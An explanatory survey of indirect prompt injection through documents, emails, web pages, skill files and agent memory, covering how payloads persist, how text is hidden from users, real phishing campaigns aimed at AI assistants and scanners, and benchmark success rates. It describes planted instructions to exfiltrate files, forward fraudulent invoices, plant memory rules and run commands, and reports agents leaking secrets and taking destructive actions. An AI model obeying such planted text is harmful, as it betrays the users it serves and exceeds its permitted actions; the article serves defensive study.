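# Indirect prompt injection through files and emails: how long it lasts and how it is noticed

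## What is indirect prompt injection, and when does it persist?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. A third party plants instructions in something the model will read later, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, and the model follows them while working for someone else. The planted text is the payload, and the route it takes to the model is the channel. The victim is the person using the system, and the attacker needs no access to it. In the older, direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the system themselves.

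The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They classified the possible harms, from data theft to self-spreading messages, and tested several on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and on mock applications they built on GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced those, so the success of any particular attack on them is now only of historical interest. But the paper also showed that an injection can keep affecting a system after it is first read, which matters more now that AI systems store much more information between sessions.

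### How planted text reaches the model

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by reading files, running code or sending email. The model itself only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, carries out its requests. When the model produces a request to open a file, the harness opens it and returns the contents to the model as text.

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, write this loop down formally. The context is all the text the model has before it when it produces its next step. At the start it holds the harness's own instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request. In each round the model either stops or calls a tool, and the harness appends the call and its result. In simplified form:

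context after round *k* = context after round *k* − 1, plus call *k*, plus result *k*

Whatever a tool fetched in round 1 is still in the model's context in round 10, in the same stream of text as the user's request, and every new step depends on all of it.

In a harmless example, an office manager asks an agent to summarise a shared document about moving to a new building. Someone with editing rights has added an instruction on page three for any AI assistant reading the file to finish with a compliment to the canteen's soup. The harness puts its own instructions and the manager's request into the context, and the model produces a request to open the document. The harness fetches the document and appends its full text to the context. The model then writes a summary that ends by praising the soup. The manager never asked for that, yet every component worked as designed. The manager may not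 have seen the added instruction either, since an attacker can hide text from people that an agent still reads. If the agent can send email, a planted instruction could also lead it to send a message the manager didn't request.

Agents are supposed to give some sources of instructions priority over others. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, gives the usual order: the developer, the operator who deploys the agent, the user, and last the environment, which includes whatever the tools return. Many systems also label each part of the context as coming from the system, the user or a tool, but nothing enforces these labels. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model has no separate mechanisms for handling instructions and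 data. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens so far. Developers can train a model to favour the user's words over a document's, which lowers the risk but doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the document.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that role labels can have little effect on how a model internally represents who is speaking. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because only the labels differed, the classifier could learn only their effect on that activity. The researchers then applied it to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The passages in which the model reasons to itself scored 85% on the classifier's measure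 of "own reasoning" with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's. The scores therefore depended almost entirely on the wording. Attacks also succeeded more often when the classifier found more confusion about who was speaking. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

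Agents can still resist injected commands. In another test in that paper, plain injected commands worked in at most 2% of runs on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they worked in 26%. Ye and colleagues suspect that models refuse these commands because they recognise familiar attacks, not because they have a firm grasp of where the text came from. If so, a low success rate on known attacks is weak evidence about new ones. Whether an injection works is a matter of probability, so researchers report rates.

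### Four ways an injection can last

In this literature, "persistent" can mean several things. The source of the injection may stay in place, so that agents read it again. The injected text may stay in the context for the rest of a session. The agent may also copy the text into stored state or pass it on in something it writes. Each situation needs a different remedy, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

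The soup document is still in the shared folder. Whenever someone asks an agent about the move, the agent opens the file and reads the injected sentence, even if the agent remembers nothing between sessions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) calls this retrieval-dependent persistence: the payload lies dormant in a document, email or calendar invitation until a query retrieves it. A question about the printers may never lead the agent to open the file, so how often the payload returns depends on what people ask. It stops returning once someone deletes the sentence from the source.

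An injection can persist within a single session even if the agent opens the file only once. If the manager then asks for a timetable and a note to the removal firm, the soup sentence stays in the context during both tasks. Greshake and colleagues noticed that in most cases the model kept following the injection for the whole conversation. Wen and colleagues measured this persistence with AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for tool-using agents. They ran an agent without defences and sorted the attacks by the round in which the payload first arrived.

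| Length of the run | Payload arrives in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 15.87% | 0% | – | – |
| 3 rounds | 40.26% | 35.00% | 0% | – |
| 4 rounds | 60.53% | 15.38% | 5.88% | 0% |

*Share of attacks that succeeded, by length of run and round of arrival, from Wen and colleagues.*

Their explanation is that an early payload has more chances to work because the model processes it again at every step. That is plausible, but the table alone is not enough to establish it. Early and late payloads may belong to different tasks. The zeros in the final round may also be partly an artefact, because an attack that needs another tool call would lengthen the run and so move it to a different row. In three-round runs, the drop from the first round to the second is also small.

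MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, notes in *Thread* that larger context windows let malicious instructions survive longer in a conversation, and that in a shared channel one person's message can affect what the agent later does for everyone else. Starting a new session with an empty context removes this kind of persistence.

Deleting the injected text does not help if the agent has already written the instruction down. Many assistants keep a memory of facts and preferences about a user, and many agents keep notes in project files. If an agent records there that summaries should end with a word about the soup, it will keep adding one even after somebody deletes the sentence or the whole document. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with memory, covers this case, in which an agent keeps an outside instruction as a rule or preference and applies it after the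 original content has gone. Greshake and colleagues had shown a toy version in 2023. They gave a GPT-4 chat application a simple store for notes, and an injection led the model to save part of the payload there. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read its last conversation from memory. It then went back to talking like a pirate, which was the payload's only instruction.

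After a context reset, stored text does nothing until something loads it into the context again. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on this point and splits the attack into four stages: the payload enters, the agent stores it, a later session loads it, and the agent acts on it. In the paper's June 2026 experiments with five models, text returned to the context every time if it was stored where the harness loads it by default, and about half the time if the agent had to look it up.

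Brodt and colleagues go further and write that always-loaded memory "guarantees" reactivation, but it guarantees only that the text returns to the context. The agent may still ignore it. Across the same experiments by Xie and colleagues, agents acted on about 65% of the payloads that had returned to the context.

Finally, the agent can pass the injection on. If the manager's summary contains the soup sentence and goes out to twenty colleagues, their agents may read it, and by then cleaning the original document and the manager's agent achieves little. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this with a mock email assistant that read an incoming message and forwarded the payload to contacts in the user's address book. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that injections can also travel between separate assistants connected only by the documents their users exchange.

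### The comparison with cross-site scripting

Indirect prompt injection resembles cross-site scripting, a web security problem that is decades old. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets code onto a page of a website that other people trust, and their browsers run it as if the site had supplied it. *Types of XSS*, a reference page from the software security foundation OWASP, distinguishes two classic forms. In reflected scripting, the site sends the attacker's input straight back, for example in an error message or search result, without storing it. In stored scripting, the site saves the input, for example as a forum comment, and serves it to people who open the page later.

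*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to agents. An ordinary indirect injection resembles the reflected form, because it acts when the agent fetches it for a particular task. An injection in the agent's memory files resembles the stored form, because it can act in any later session that loads those files, long after the attacker has left. Xie and colleagues use the same model and add that whether an injection is direct or indirect does not determine whether it ends with the session or outlives it.

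A poisoned document in a shared folder fits this distinction imperfectly. The server hands it to every agent that asks for it, much like a forum comment, but by the reasoning in *Bad Memory* it would count as reflected. It helps to ask whose storage holds the text. While the text is only in the shared document, the agent's own state is clean. Once the agent saves it in a note, the text is part of that state, and the document's owner can no longer remove it.

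A stored script normally runs the same way each time a vulnerable page loads, while a stored instruction works only some of the time. A script also has to stay intact to run, whereas an agent may summarise or reword an instruction when saving it and still follow the new version later, so a search for the original wording can miss it.

Prompt injection differs most from the older web attacks in its remedy. For pages that a server builds, OWASP recommends output encoding, which converts special characters so that the browser displays the text instead of running it. This works because browsers treat text and code differently. Language models make no such distinction, so David C doubts that anyone will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as developers can mitigate the older attacks.

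### Attack success rate and persistence rate

The experiments repeatedly use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent carries out the payload's instructions. The persistence rate is the share of trials in which the payload is still in the stored files at the end of a series of sessions. These rates can differ because an agent can ignore a payload that stays in the files, or act on one that is later removed.

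Suppose the soup sentence is in a project's instruction file, which the harness loads at the start of every session. A researcher runs ten trials, each with three sessions of ordinary work, and counts a trial as a success if the agent praises the soup at any point. The results here are invented.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent praised the soup | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
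| Sentence still in the file at the end | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The attack success rate is 10% and the persistence rate is 90%. In trial 7 the agent deleted the sentence; in most of the others it ignored the sentence and left it in place. The attack success rate alone understates the risk, because after nine of the ten trials the next session starts with the payload still in place, possibly under a different model that is more likely to follow it. Conversely, if the agent obeys an emailed request in nine trials out of ten and never saves it, the attack success rate is 90% and the persistence rate is zero.

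Real agents produce the first pattern. In July 2026 experiments by Gadgil and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 never followed a planted instruction to expose the user's private login key, but the instruction was still in the file at the end of all ten trials.

For attacks that cross from one session to another, even the success rate on its own can mislead. Xie and colleagues break it into three factors:

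success rate = share stored × share of those loaded again × share of those acted on

On their simulated shopping tasks, GLM-5.1 stored only 37% of the payloads but acted on every one that was later retrieved, for an overall rate of 34.6%. Llama-3.1-8B stored 96.3% and acted on 39.6% of those retrieved, for an overall rate of 28.4%. The overall rates are close, but Llama was more vulnerable at the storage step and GLM-5.1 at the action step, so a check on what gets written to memory would have far more payloads to catch with Llama.

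Gadgil and colleagues ran ten trials for each combination of model and attack, so a result of zero successful attacks does not rule out a substantial success rate. An attack that works one time in five would still fail in all ten independent trials about 11% of the time.

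## Why does the agent read text that the user does not see?

If the office manager opened the moving document to find out where the remark about soup came from, the page might look normal. The screen shows one program's rendering of a document or email. The harness usually gives the model either text extracted from the file or the file's source, which can contain different words from the rendering.

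Most of the difference between what the agent reads and what the user sees has innocent causes. A program that extracts text usually keeps the words and drops the formatting, which is meant for human readers, so a sentence in the same colour as the background looks to the agent like any other. Agents also have legitimate uses for details that a screen leaves out, such as a sender's full address or the destination of a link. Attackers exploit the difference by putting text where the harness will read it but the user won't see it.

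### Where the display and the model's input differ

Formatted email uses HTML, the markup language of web pages. The markup controls the size, colour and position of text, and the source can contain comments that are not displayed. Paubox, which sells secure email services, explains that a recipient sees only the displayed content, while an AI-based scanner processes the full source, including text with a font size of zero. An email assistant also receives this hidden text if its harness passes it the source.

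Many emails also carry their message twice, once in HTML and once in plain text for programs that can't display HTML. The two versions should match, but the sender can make them differ. In TechRepublic's *Scammers Are Targeting AI Agents*, Daniel Rapp of the security firm Proofpoint describes recent attacks in which they were completely different. Mail programs normally show the HTML version, so an agent that reads the plain text may read a different message from the one the user sees.

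Some characters don't display at all. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a largely obsolete set that mirrors the ordinary alphabet. Typical fonts and programs draw nothing for most of these characters, but any software that is given a copy of the text still receives them (Microsoft, 2026). Whether a message written this way has any effect depends on the model. In August 2025, Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* examined a coding tool that offers a choice of models. The tool's own model, SWE-1, seemed to register the invisible characters but couldn't yet interpret them as instructions, while some of the other models did so reliably.

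Documents can also contain text that the user does not see. A PDF can hold a picture of a page with a separate layer of text behind it, which is how a scanned contract becomes searchable. Shekhar, in *Attachment-Borne Attacks*, adds metadata, form fields and embedded objects, and points out that an agent extracting an invoice's text also reads the part that never appears when a person opens the file. Word-processor files can contain comments and tracked changes that the reader has hidden, and presentations have speaker notes. Whether these reach the model depends on the software the harness uses to convert the file.

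An attacker may not need to hide anything, because a coding agent can read dozens of project files that its user never opens, including an instruction file that nobody has looked at for months. An agent may also read page forty of an attached report when the user does not. Even in a short email, visible text can be enough. Ahmed (2026) reported such a case in September in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*.

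### Hidden from which view?

Whether an injection is hidden depends on how the content is viewed. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies injections along nine dimensions, each with two categories. One dimension is visibility, and an injection counts as hidden if the agent receives it but a specified view of the content, such as a mail window, browser page or screen reader, omits or conceals it. Whether a particular user notices the text makes no difference, so an instruction in an unopened project file counts as visible if an ordinary editor would display it.

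Their email example shows that whether a payload is hidden depends on what the interface displays. A user asks an assistant who else is coming to a networking event. The payload is an instruction to email all the user's cloud files to an outsider and then delete the sent message. In the first version, the payload is in the body of an email. In the second, the researchers move the same words to a metadata field and leave the body empty. The assistant receives both the body and the metadata, but the mail interface displays only the body, so the payload is now hidden. It would count as visible again if the interface displayed that metadata field.

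The researchers constructed this example. They assumed a mail program and an assistant with these properties and did not run the attack, so the example does not show how many real products have this gap. They constructed another example for an assistant that can read image metadata and has a persistent memory. The payload, placed in the metadata of an email attachment, is an instruction to save a rule for a future session while finishing the requested summary as normal. If the attack worked, the user would see an ordinary email and a correct summary, and the rule would already be in the assistant's memory.

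Text can be visible even if a person couldn't understand it. Chang and colleagues count an encoded string on a page as visible, although most readers couldn't tell what it means. Software may still be able to read text that is hidden from people. For example, a detector that reads the full HTML can see the comments in it.

Of the six publicly documented attacks on real systems that the paper examines, only one uses hidden text. In that demonstration, a security researcher added invisible characters to a skill, which is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. The original was a legitimate skill on security practices from OpenAI's curated collection. When a user invoked the altered copy in Anthropic's Claude, the model received a hidden instruction to run a command. The user trusted the file and would not have seen the added text in an ordinary inspection.

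The other five attacks used visible text. In one, the payload was in a public issue on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and read like a normal problem report. When the user asked an agent to deal with the issue, the agent copied information from private projects into a public one. The six cases were chosen for their variety, so the proportion is not an estimate of how common hidden attacks are. But most of the nine benchmarks analysed in the paper also use mainly visible text, so a good score on those benchmarks is mainly evidence about attacks that a person could have read.

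### What security firms have found in real mail

Counts of emails with hidden text can be a poor measure of prompt injection. Microsoft searched the email passing through its security product for invisible Unicode tag characters, hoping to find instructions to AI systems. Its first rule also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After Microsoft excluded these, the search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Weekday volumes later peaked at 2.37 million, and the surge lasted about three months.

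Almost all of it came from one phishing campaign offering business loans. Microsoft's researchers examined a sample and found no instructions to AI systems. The senders had put single invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that filters looking for those words would miss them.

Many real injections target AI-based filters rather than the recipient's assistant, and try to get them to classify a malicious email as harmless. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email of 6 September 2025 that posed as a Booking.com invoice and contained hidden text telling any language model to classify it as benign. Scholten and Filar, who worked for Sublime Security, wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (June 2026) that attacks on security tools made up almost all the prompt injection the company was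 seeing in real use. Paubox relays an estimate that the technique accounted for less than 1% of observed phishing.

Sublime Security's product page *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "indirect" injection for text intended to sway a security system's verdict, and "direct" injection for text that tells an agent to do something. In the usual terminology, both are indirect.

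Two reports from October 2026 concern attacks on the recipient's own assistant. Barracuda, an email security company, had already found malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails by July 2025, according to its *Threat Spotlight* (2025). On 7 October 2026 it described a campaign aimed at both people and assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the sample email looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that judge a sender's reputation. To target the human reader, it included a password-protected attachment that led to credential theft or malware, with the password in the message.

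If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden text might lead the assistant to describe it as legitimate or urgent in a summary, prompting the recipient to open it. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for a summarising assistant to add a false priority task about changing a supplier's payment details. Another example was a résumé containing a hidden request for a perfect score from an AI screening tool. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino doesn't report any assistant complying.

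On 22 October 2026 Sublime observed an invoice fraud with a more specific request. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the emails carried invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company and went mostly to financial controllers. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the target organisation, invented earlier replies to make the thread look established, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. In hidden text, they asked any agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its PDF, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the target organisation. This would have put the false invoice in front of the people or software that process real ones, without the agent having to make a payment or steal data. An agent with permission to forward mail could have done it in one step.

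Trent doesn't give the number of messages and says only that compliance is possible. Sublime tried the email on several models, which Trent doesn't name. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and others recognised an injection and recommended reporting the message. None of these responses was what the attacker wanted. The results cover only what the models wrote, so they don't show how often an agent with a forwarding tool would have used it.

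There is much less evidence that these attacks succeed than that they are attempted. Sublime's Wescott told IT Brew about a few dozen unique cases in one week of hidden text aimed at AI filters, but added, "We did not see it work." The security firm Darktrace is slightly less reassuring. Its *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) calls email prompt injection an emerging threat with a handful of documented victims.

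Successful attacks are easier to find in laboratory tests. Forcepoint, another security firm, gave an unprotected summariser two emails, one ordinary and one with a hidden payload. The second summary had different dates, left out much of the information and gave an invoice amount more than five times the real one, with no sign of tampering. Researchers have also shown that email can compromise a deployed assistant, most famously through the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

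Barracuda, Sublime, Darktrace, Forcepoint and Microsoft all sell email protection, so they have a commercial interest in making the threat look serious. This is a reason to be cautious about their predictions and about campaigns they describe without giving numbers. The same interest makes Wescott's admission more credible, since a confirmed success would have been good advertising. But the lack of confirmed successes is only weak evidence that assistants resist these emails, because a company that screens messages on arrival may never learn what an assistant did with those it let through, and the victim may not know either.

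### Why opening the original may not reveal an injection

A user who suspects an injection will probably reopen the email or document in the same program that hid the text the first time. If the payload is in a comment, a metadata field or the unused plain-text version, the user still won't see it. Chang and colleagues likewise point out that a human approver who inspects the source can catch an injection only if the review screen shows what the agent received.

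Even if the user saw all the text that the agent reads, they would still have to recognise the injection. It might be in code or in a language they don't know, or it might look like ordinary business. Chang and colleagues give the example of an email asking for details of a company's stock-market listing. The user couldn't tell from the wording alone whether it was a reasonable request from a colleague or an attack by an outsider.

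The user may also be looking at the wrong file. The instruction could have come from an attachment, another document the agent opened, or a note it saved weeks earlier. Someone may also have edited the original since the agent read it. The best record of what the agent read is the text that the harness added to its context, if the harness logs that text and the user can access the log.

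## Does the delivery channel change whether an agent obeys?

In published tests, agents usually obey instructions planted in files more often than those in emails, and they obey those in web pages least often. The size of the gap depends on the model and the harness, and part of it may come from how well the researchers wrote the attacks for each channel.

### ClawSafety's three channels

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) directly compares three channels for delivering the payload: a skill file in the workspace, an email that seems to come from a trusted colleague, and a web page that the agent reads for its task. Its 120 test cases cover five professional settings: software engineering, finance, healthcare administration, law, and DevOps (running computer infrastructure). Each setting has a simulated workspace with 50 to 60 files, an inbox and a handful of named colleagues.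 Each combination of setting and channel has eight cases, so each channel has 40.

Each case is a conversation of up to 64 turns. The agent does ordinary work for the first 45, encounters the payload in turns 46 to 48, and then writes summaries, emails and checklists in which it may follow the payload's instructions. The researchers intercepted anything that would have left the test environment. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the whole harmful action, and they used the majority result of three runs. There were 2,520 runs across all models and harnesses.

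The main tests used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their files and email.

| Model on OpenClaw | Overall | Skill file | Email | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
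| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| Average of the five | 59.7% | 75.5% | 60.5% | 43.0% |

*Attack success rates from Wei and colleagues. The averages in the last row are calculated from their figures.*

The paper's own averages are 69.4% for skill files, 60.5% for emails and 38.4% for web pages. They differ from the last row because they also include Sonnet 4.6 on two other harnesses, so the most resistant model counts three times.

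The channels rank in the same order for all five models, but the choice of model matters about as much as the channel. Web pages worked more often against GPT-5.1 than skill files did against Sonnet 4.6. The shared ranking is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all five models faced the same 120 cases. If the skill cases were unusually well written, they would succeed more often against every model. Against Sonnet 4.6, skill files succeeded only four more times than emails (22 versus 18, out of 40 each).

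Success rates also varied with the kind of harm. Attacks that aimed to get confidential data into the agent's output succeeded 65% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 93% against GPT-5.1. Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action through any channel, while GPT-5.1 did each in 60% to 63% of cases. The benchmark has only about 15 cases of each, so Sonnet 4.6's true rate could be well above zero. Attacks worked almost twice as often in the DevOps setting as in the legal one.

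### Trust in the source

Wei and colleagues attribute the ranking of the channels to how much the agent trusts each source. OpenClaw agents treat a skill file as an operating procedure. How they treat an email depends on who seems to have sent it. They check web content against local files and usually prefer the local version when the two disagree.

The office manager's agent could find the soup instruction in the team's skill file for writing summaries, in an email, or on the removal firm's website. It would look like house style in the skill file, a colleague's request in the email, and a stranger's remark on the website. On this account, the agent should be most likely to praise the soup if the instruction is in the skill file and least likely if it is on the website.

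One experiment tests the role of trust. The researchers took eight data-theft cases from the DevOps setting, each with five fake secrets in the workspace. In the normal version, the workspace named the agent's colleagues, and the names matched the senders of the planted emails. Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 secrets in this version, and 19 when the researchers replaced the names with job titles. Because the adversarial text stayed the same, this is better evidence for the trust explanation than the comparison between channels. However, the experiment covers only eight cases with one model in one setting.

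The sender's role also seemed to matter, though not in order of seniority. In the finance setting, an email in the name of the treasurer, who was responsible for the payment, got Sonnet 4.6 to disclose configuration data, but one in the name of the chief financial officer failed. Emails from junior staff and automated accounts did worse still, and the agent always rejected unknown addresses. Wei and colleagues conclude that agents consider whether the sender would plausibly make the request. That may be right, but the wording could also explain some of the difference, because the treasurer's email was a routine cross-check and the chief financial officer's was a broader request.

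Similarly, when a script already in use in the workspace was altered, Sonnet 4.6 ran it without inspecting it again, but it read a comparable new script and refused to run it.

### Differences in the quality of the attacks

ClawSafety refined its attacks separately for each of three channels and dropped designs that the models detected. The email attacks went through five generations and the web attacks through 23 versions. The finished attacks therefore differ between channels in their wording, their method of causing harm and the amount of supporting material around them. At least one successful email design also relied on false information planted in other workspace files, although the stated rules allow the attacker only one channel.

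Small differences in wording can change the result. Three of the web cases used the same delivery, visual style and target data, and differed only in phrasing. Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack in one case, accepted it completely in another, and in the third rejected it but repeated the attacker's value in its warning.

The drop from 75.5% to 60.5% is therefore not an estimate of what would happen if an attacker moved a payload from a skill file to an email. Weak attacks are a less likely explanation for the low rate for web pages, because the researchers worked on the web page attacks for 23 rounds and those attacks still had the lowest success rate against every model.

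### The same attacks in emails and files

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) made a cleaner comparison because it delivered the same 50 attacks to OpenClaw by email, in a text file on the agent's server and in a public web post. The attacks combined ten templates with five harmful goals, such as switching off the firewall, sending out a summary of private emails or transferring cryptocurrency. OpenClaw ran on a real server with live test accounts, including a Gmail inbox and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance.

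| Model | Email | Local file | Web post |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20% | 34% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 30% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 6% | 50% | 0% |
| Average | 9.2% | 25.2% | 4.0% |

*Attack success rates from Zhao and colleagues, with 50 cases in each cell. The averages are calculated from their figures.*

The injection succeeded more often through the local file than through the email for four of the five models, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the difference was a single case. Zhao and colleagues ran each case only once, so the gap for Kimi K2.5, six successes against three, could easily be chance, but the gap for GLM-5, 25 against three, could not. The file was an ordinary to-do list that the agent read as part of a task, so the special status of skill files can't explain the result. The agent may trust anything already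 on the user's machine more, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test that, and the agent read the file and the email during different tasks.

Both benchmarks tested Kimi K2.5 on OpenClaw. Planted emails succeeded against it 60% of the time in ClawSafety and 6% of the time in LivePI. The model, harness and channel were the same, so something else caused the tenfold difference. Conversation length may have contributed. In a sample of eight finance cases, Wei and colleagues found that the success rate against Sonnet 4.6 rose from 50% in ten-turn conversations to 77.5% in 64-turn ones. An effect of that size would explain only a small part of the difference, and the rest probably comes from the attacks. LivePI used general templates to request conspicuous actions, while ClawSafety tailored its attacks to each workspace and often needed the agent only to include the wrong information in a document.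 For this model, at least, those choices mattered much more than whether the payload came in an email or a file.

### Stored memory and poisoned skills

A third benchmark, *AGENTCANARY* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers more routes but in less detail. It tested twelve models on OpenClaw and counted an outcome as unsafe if a judge model gave it 0.5 or less on a safety scale from 0 to 1. The unsafe rate averaged 9% for instructions in outside content, 42% for instructions already in the agent's memory and 62% for poisoned skills whose harmful part was disguised.

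The 9% comes from 181 tasks that use emails, files, chat messages, calendar entries and other carriers. The main results pool these carriers, so they can't show whether emails or files are more dangerous. They do show that a model's resistance to one route is a poor predictor of its resistance to another. GPT-5.4 had an unsafe outcome in 38.5% of the memory tasks, but in no more than 1.1% of the outside-content tasks under any of three attack templates. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model with a rate below 5% on both types of task.

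Li and colleagues suggest that agents trust what they retrieve from memory and don't check it as they would new material. Their suggestion fits the trust explanation, but the tasks also differed. The memory tests began with the payload already stored, so they didn't test whether an agent would refuse to save it. The poisoned skills contained harmful code as well as text, and disguising them made a large difference. For Qwen3.5-397B, the unsafe rate rose from 13.7% with the original skills to 76.5% with the disguised ones.

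Wording also had a large effect. With the channel and tasks unchanged, switching between standard attack templates changed the unsafe rate for Qwen3.5-397B from 0.6% to 24.9%. The judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored its own results as well as those of the other models, and it ranked first overall. A small pilot had suggested that it agreed best with human judgement.

### The effect of the harness

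Wei and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 on two more harnesses: Nanobot, a lightweight alternative to OpenClaw, and NemoClaw, Nvidia's version of OpenClaw, which adds restrictions on files and network access.

| Sonnet 4.6 on | Overall | Skill file | Email | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% |
| Nanobot | 48.6% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% |
| NemoClaw | 45.8% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% |

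*Attack success rates from Wei and colleagues.*

The order reversed on Nanobot, where attacks through emails succeeded more often than those through skill files, and the gap disappeared on NemoClaw. The paper treats this as proof that safety depends on the combination of model and harness. That conclusion is reasonable, but these numbers support it only weakly. A rate of 33.3% is impossible with 40 cases, and all the percentages for these two extra harnesses are consistent with 24 cases per channel. If there were 24, emails led on Nanobot by 15 successes to 12. Those cases may also come from only some of the five settings, in which case the results for OpenClaw and the other harnesses would be partly based on different cases.

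In LivePI, Zhao and colleagues posted harmful requests in WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack groups that included the agent. All 15 attacks worked on all five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which had resisted 99 of the 100 attacks by email and local file. The researchers traced the problem to OpenClaw's code, which gave messages from group members the same role label as messages from the user, while tool results had a separate label.

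The label may not be the whole cause. Ye and colleagues found that wording mattered far more than role labels in one model, and the group-chat attacks were worded differently from the emails, as direct requests to the agent. Either way, five models from five developers failed completely on the same harness, so the handling of chat messages is a more likely cause than a weakness in any one model.

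A harness can also stop an action after the model attempts it. Zhao and colleagues added a filter on incoming text and rules that could block a tool call or send it to a person for approval. This reduced the attack success rate on GPT-5.3-Codex from 27.2% to zero. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, the rules interrupted nine of 899 tool calls. The researchers had written some of the rules for the same kinds of harm that the benchmark tests, so they don't claim that the protection would hold against other kinds.

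In AgentCanary, the effect of the harness depended on the model. Li and colleagues ran eight open-weight models on OpenClaw, Hermes and NanoClaw and gave each a combined score out of 100 for avoiding harm, recognising the attack and finishing the user's task. The averages for the three harnesses were within two points of each other, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 59.0 on OpenClaw to 43.8 on Hermes, while GLM-5 rose from 62.3 to 71.7. Some of DeepSeek's drop came from tasks it failed to finish because Hermes was stricter about tool permissions, so a lower score doesn't always mean that the agent obeyed more attacks.

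### Developers' results from autumn 2026

Developers have released newer versions of the models in these benchmarks and report large improvements. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model is more resistant to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6, which did best in ClawSafety.

OpenAI has published more detailed figures. It attacks its models with GPT-Red, an AI system trained to find successful attacks, and measures how often they resist instructions in third-party content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026 these indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, gives a resistance rate of 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, so 0.21% of attacks succeeded. The card doesn't specify whether the released product's extra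 safeguards were on during this test. The success rate against GPT-6 Sol was higher, at 2.87%, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), which cites an OpenAI update of 7 October.

The same September card includes an outside test by the security company Gray Swan, run with the safeguards on. It used 1,810 attacks selected from the company's public competition, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither this test nor OpenAI's own gives a separate rate for emails or files, so they don't show whether the gap between those channels has narrowed. OpenAI also dropped two older injection tests because recent models had almost stopped failing them.

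The 0.21% and the 8.5% for the same model come from different attacks, but they also count different things. The first is a rate per attempt and the second a rate over 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 0.21%, this gives about a 3% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts and 19% in 100. Repetition matters especially for email because an attacker can easily send another message.

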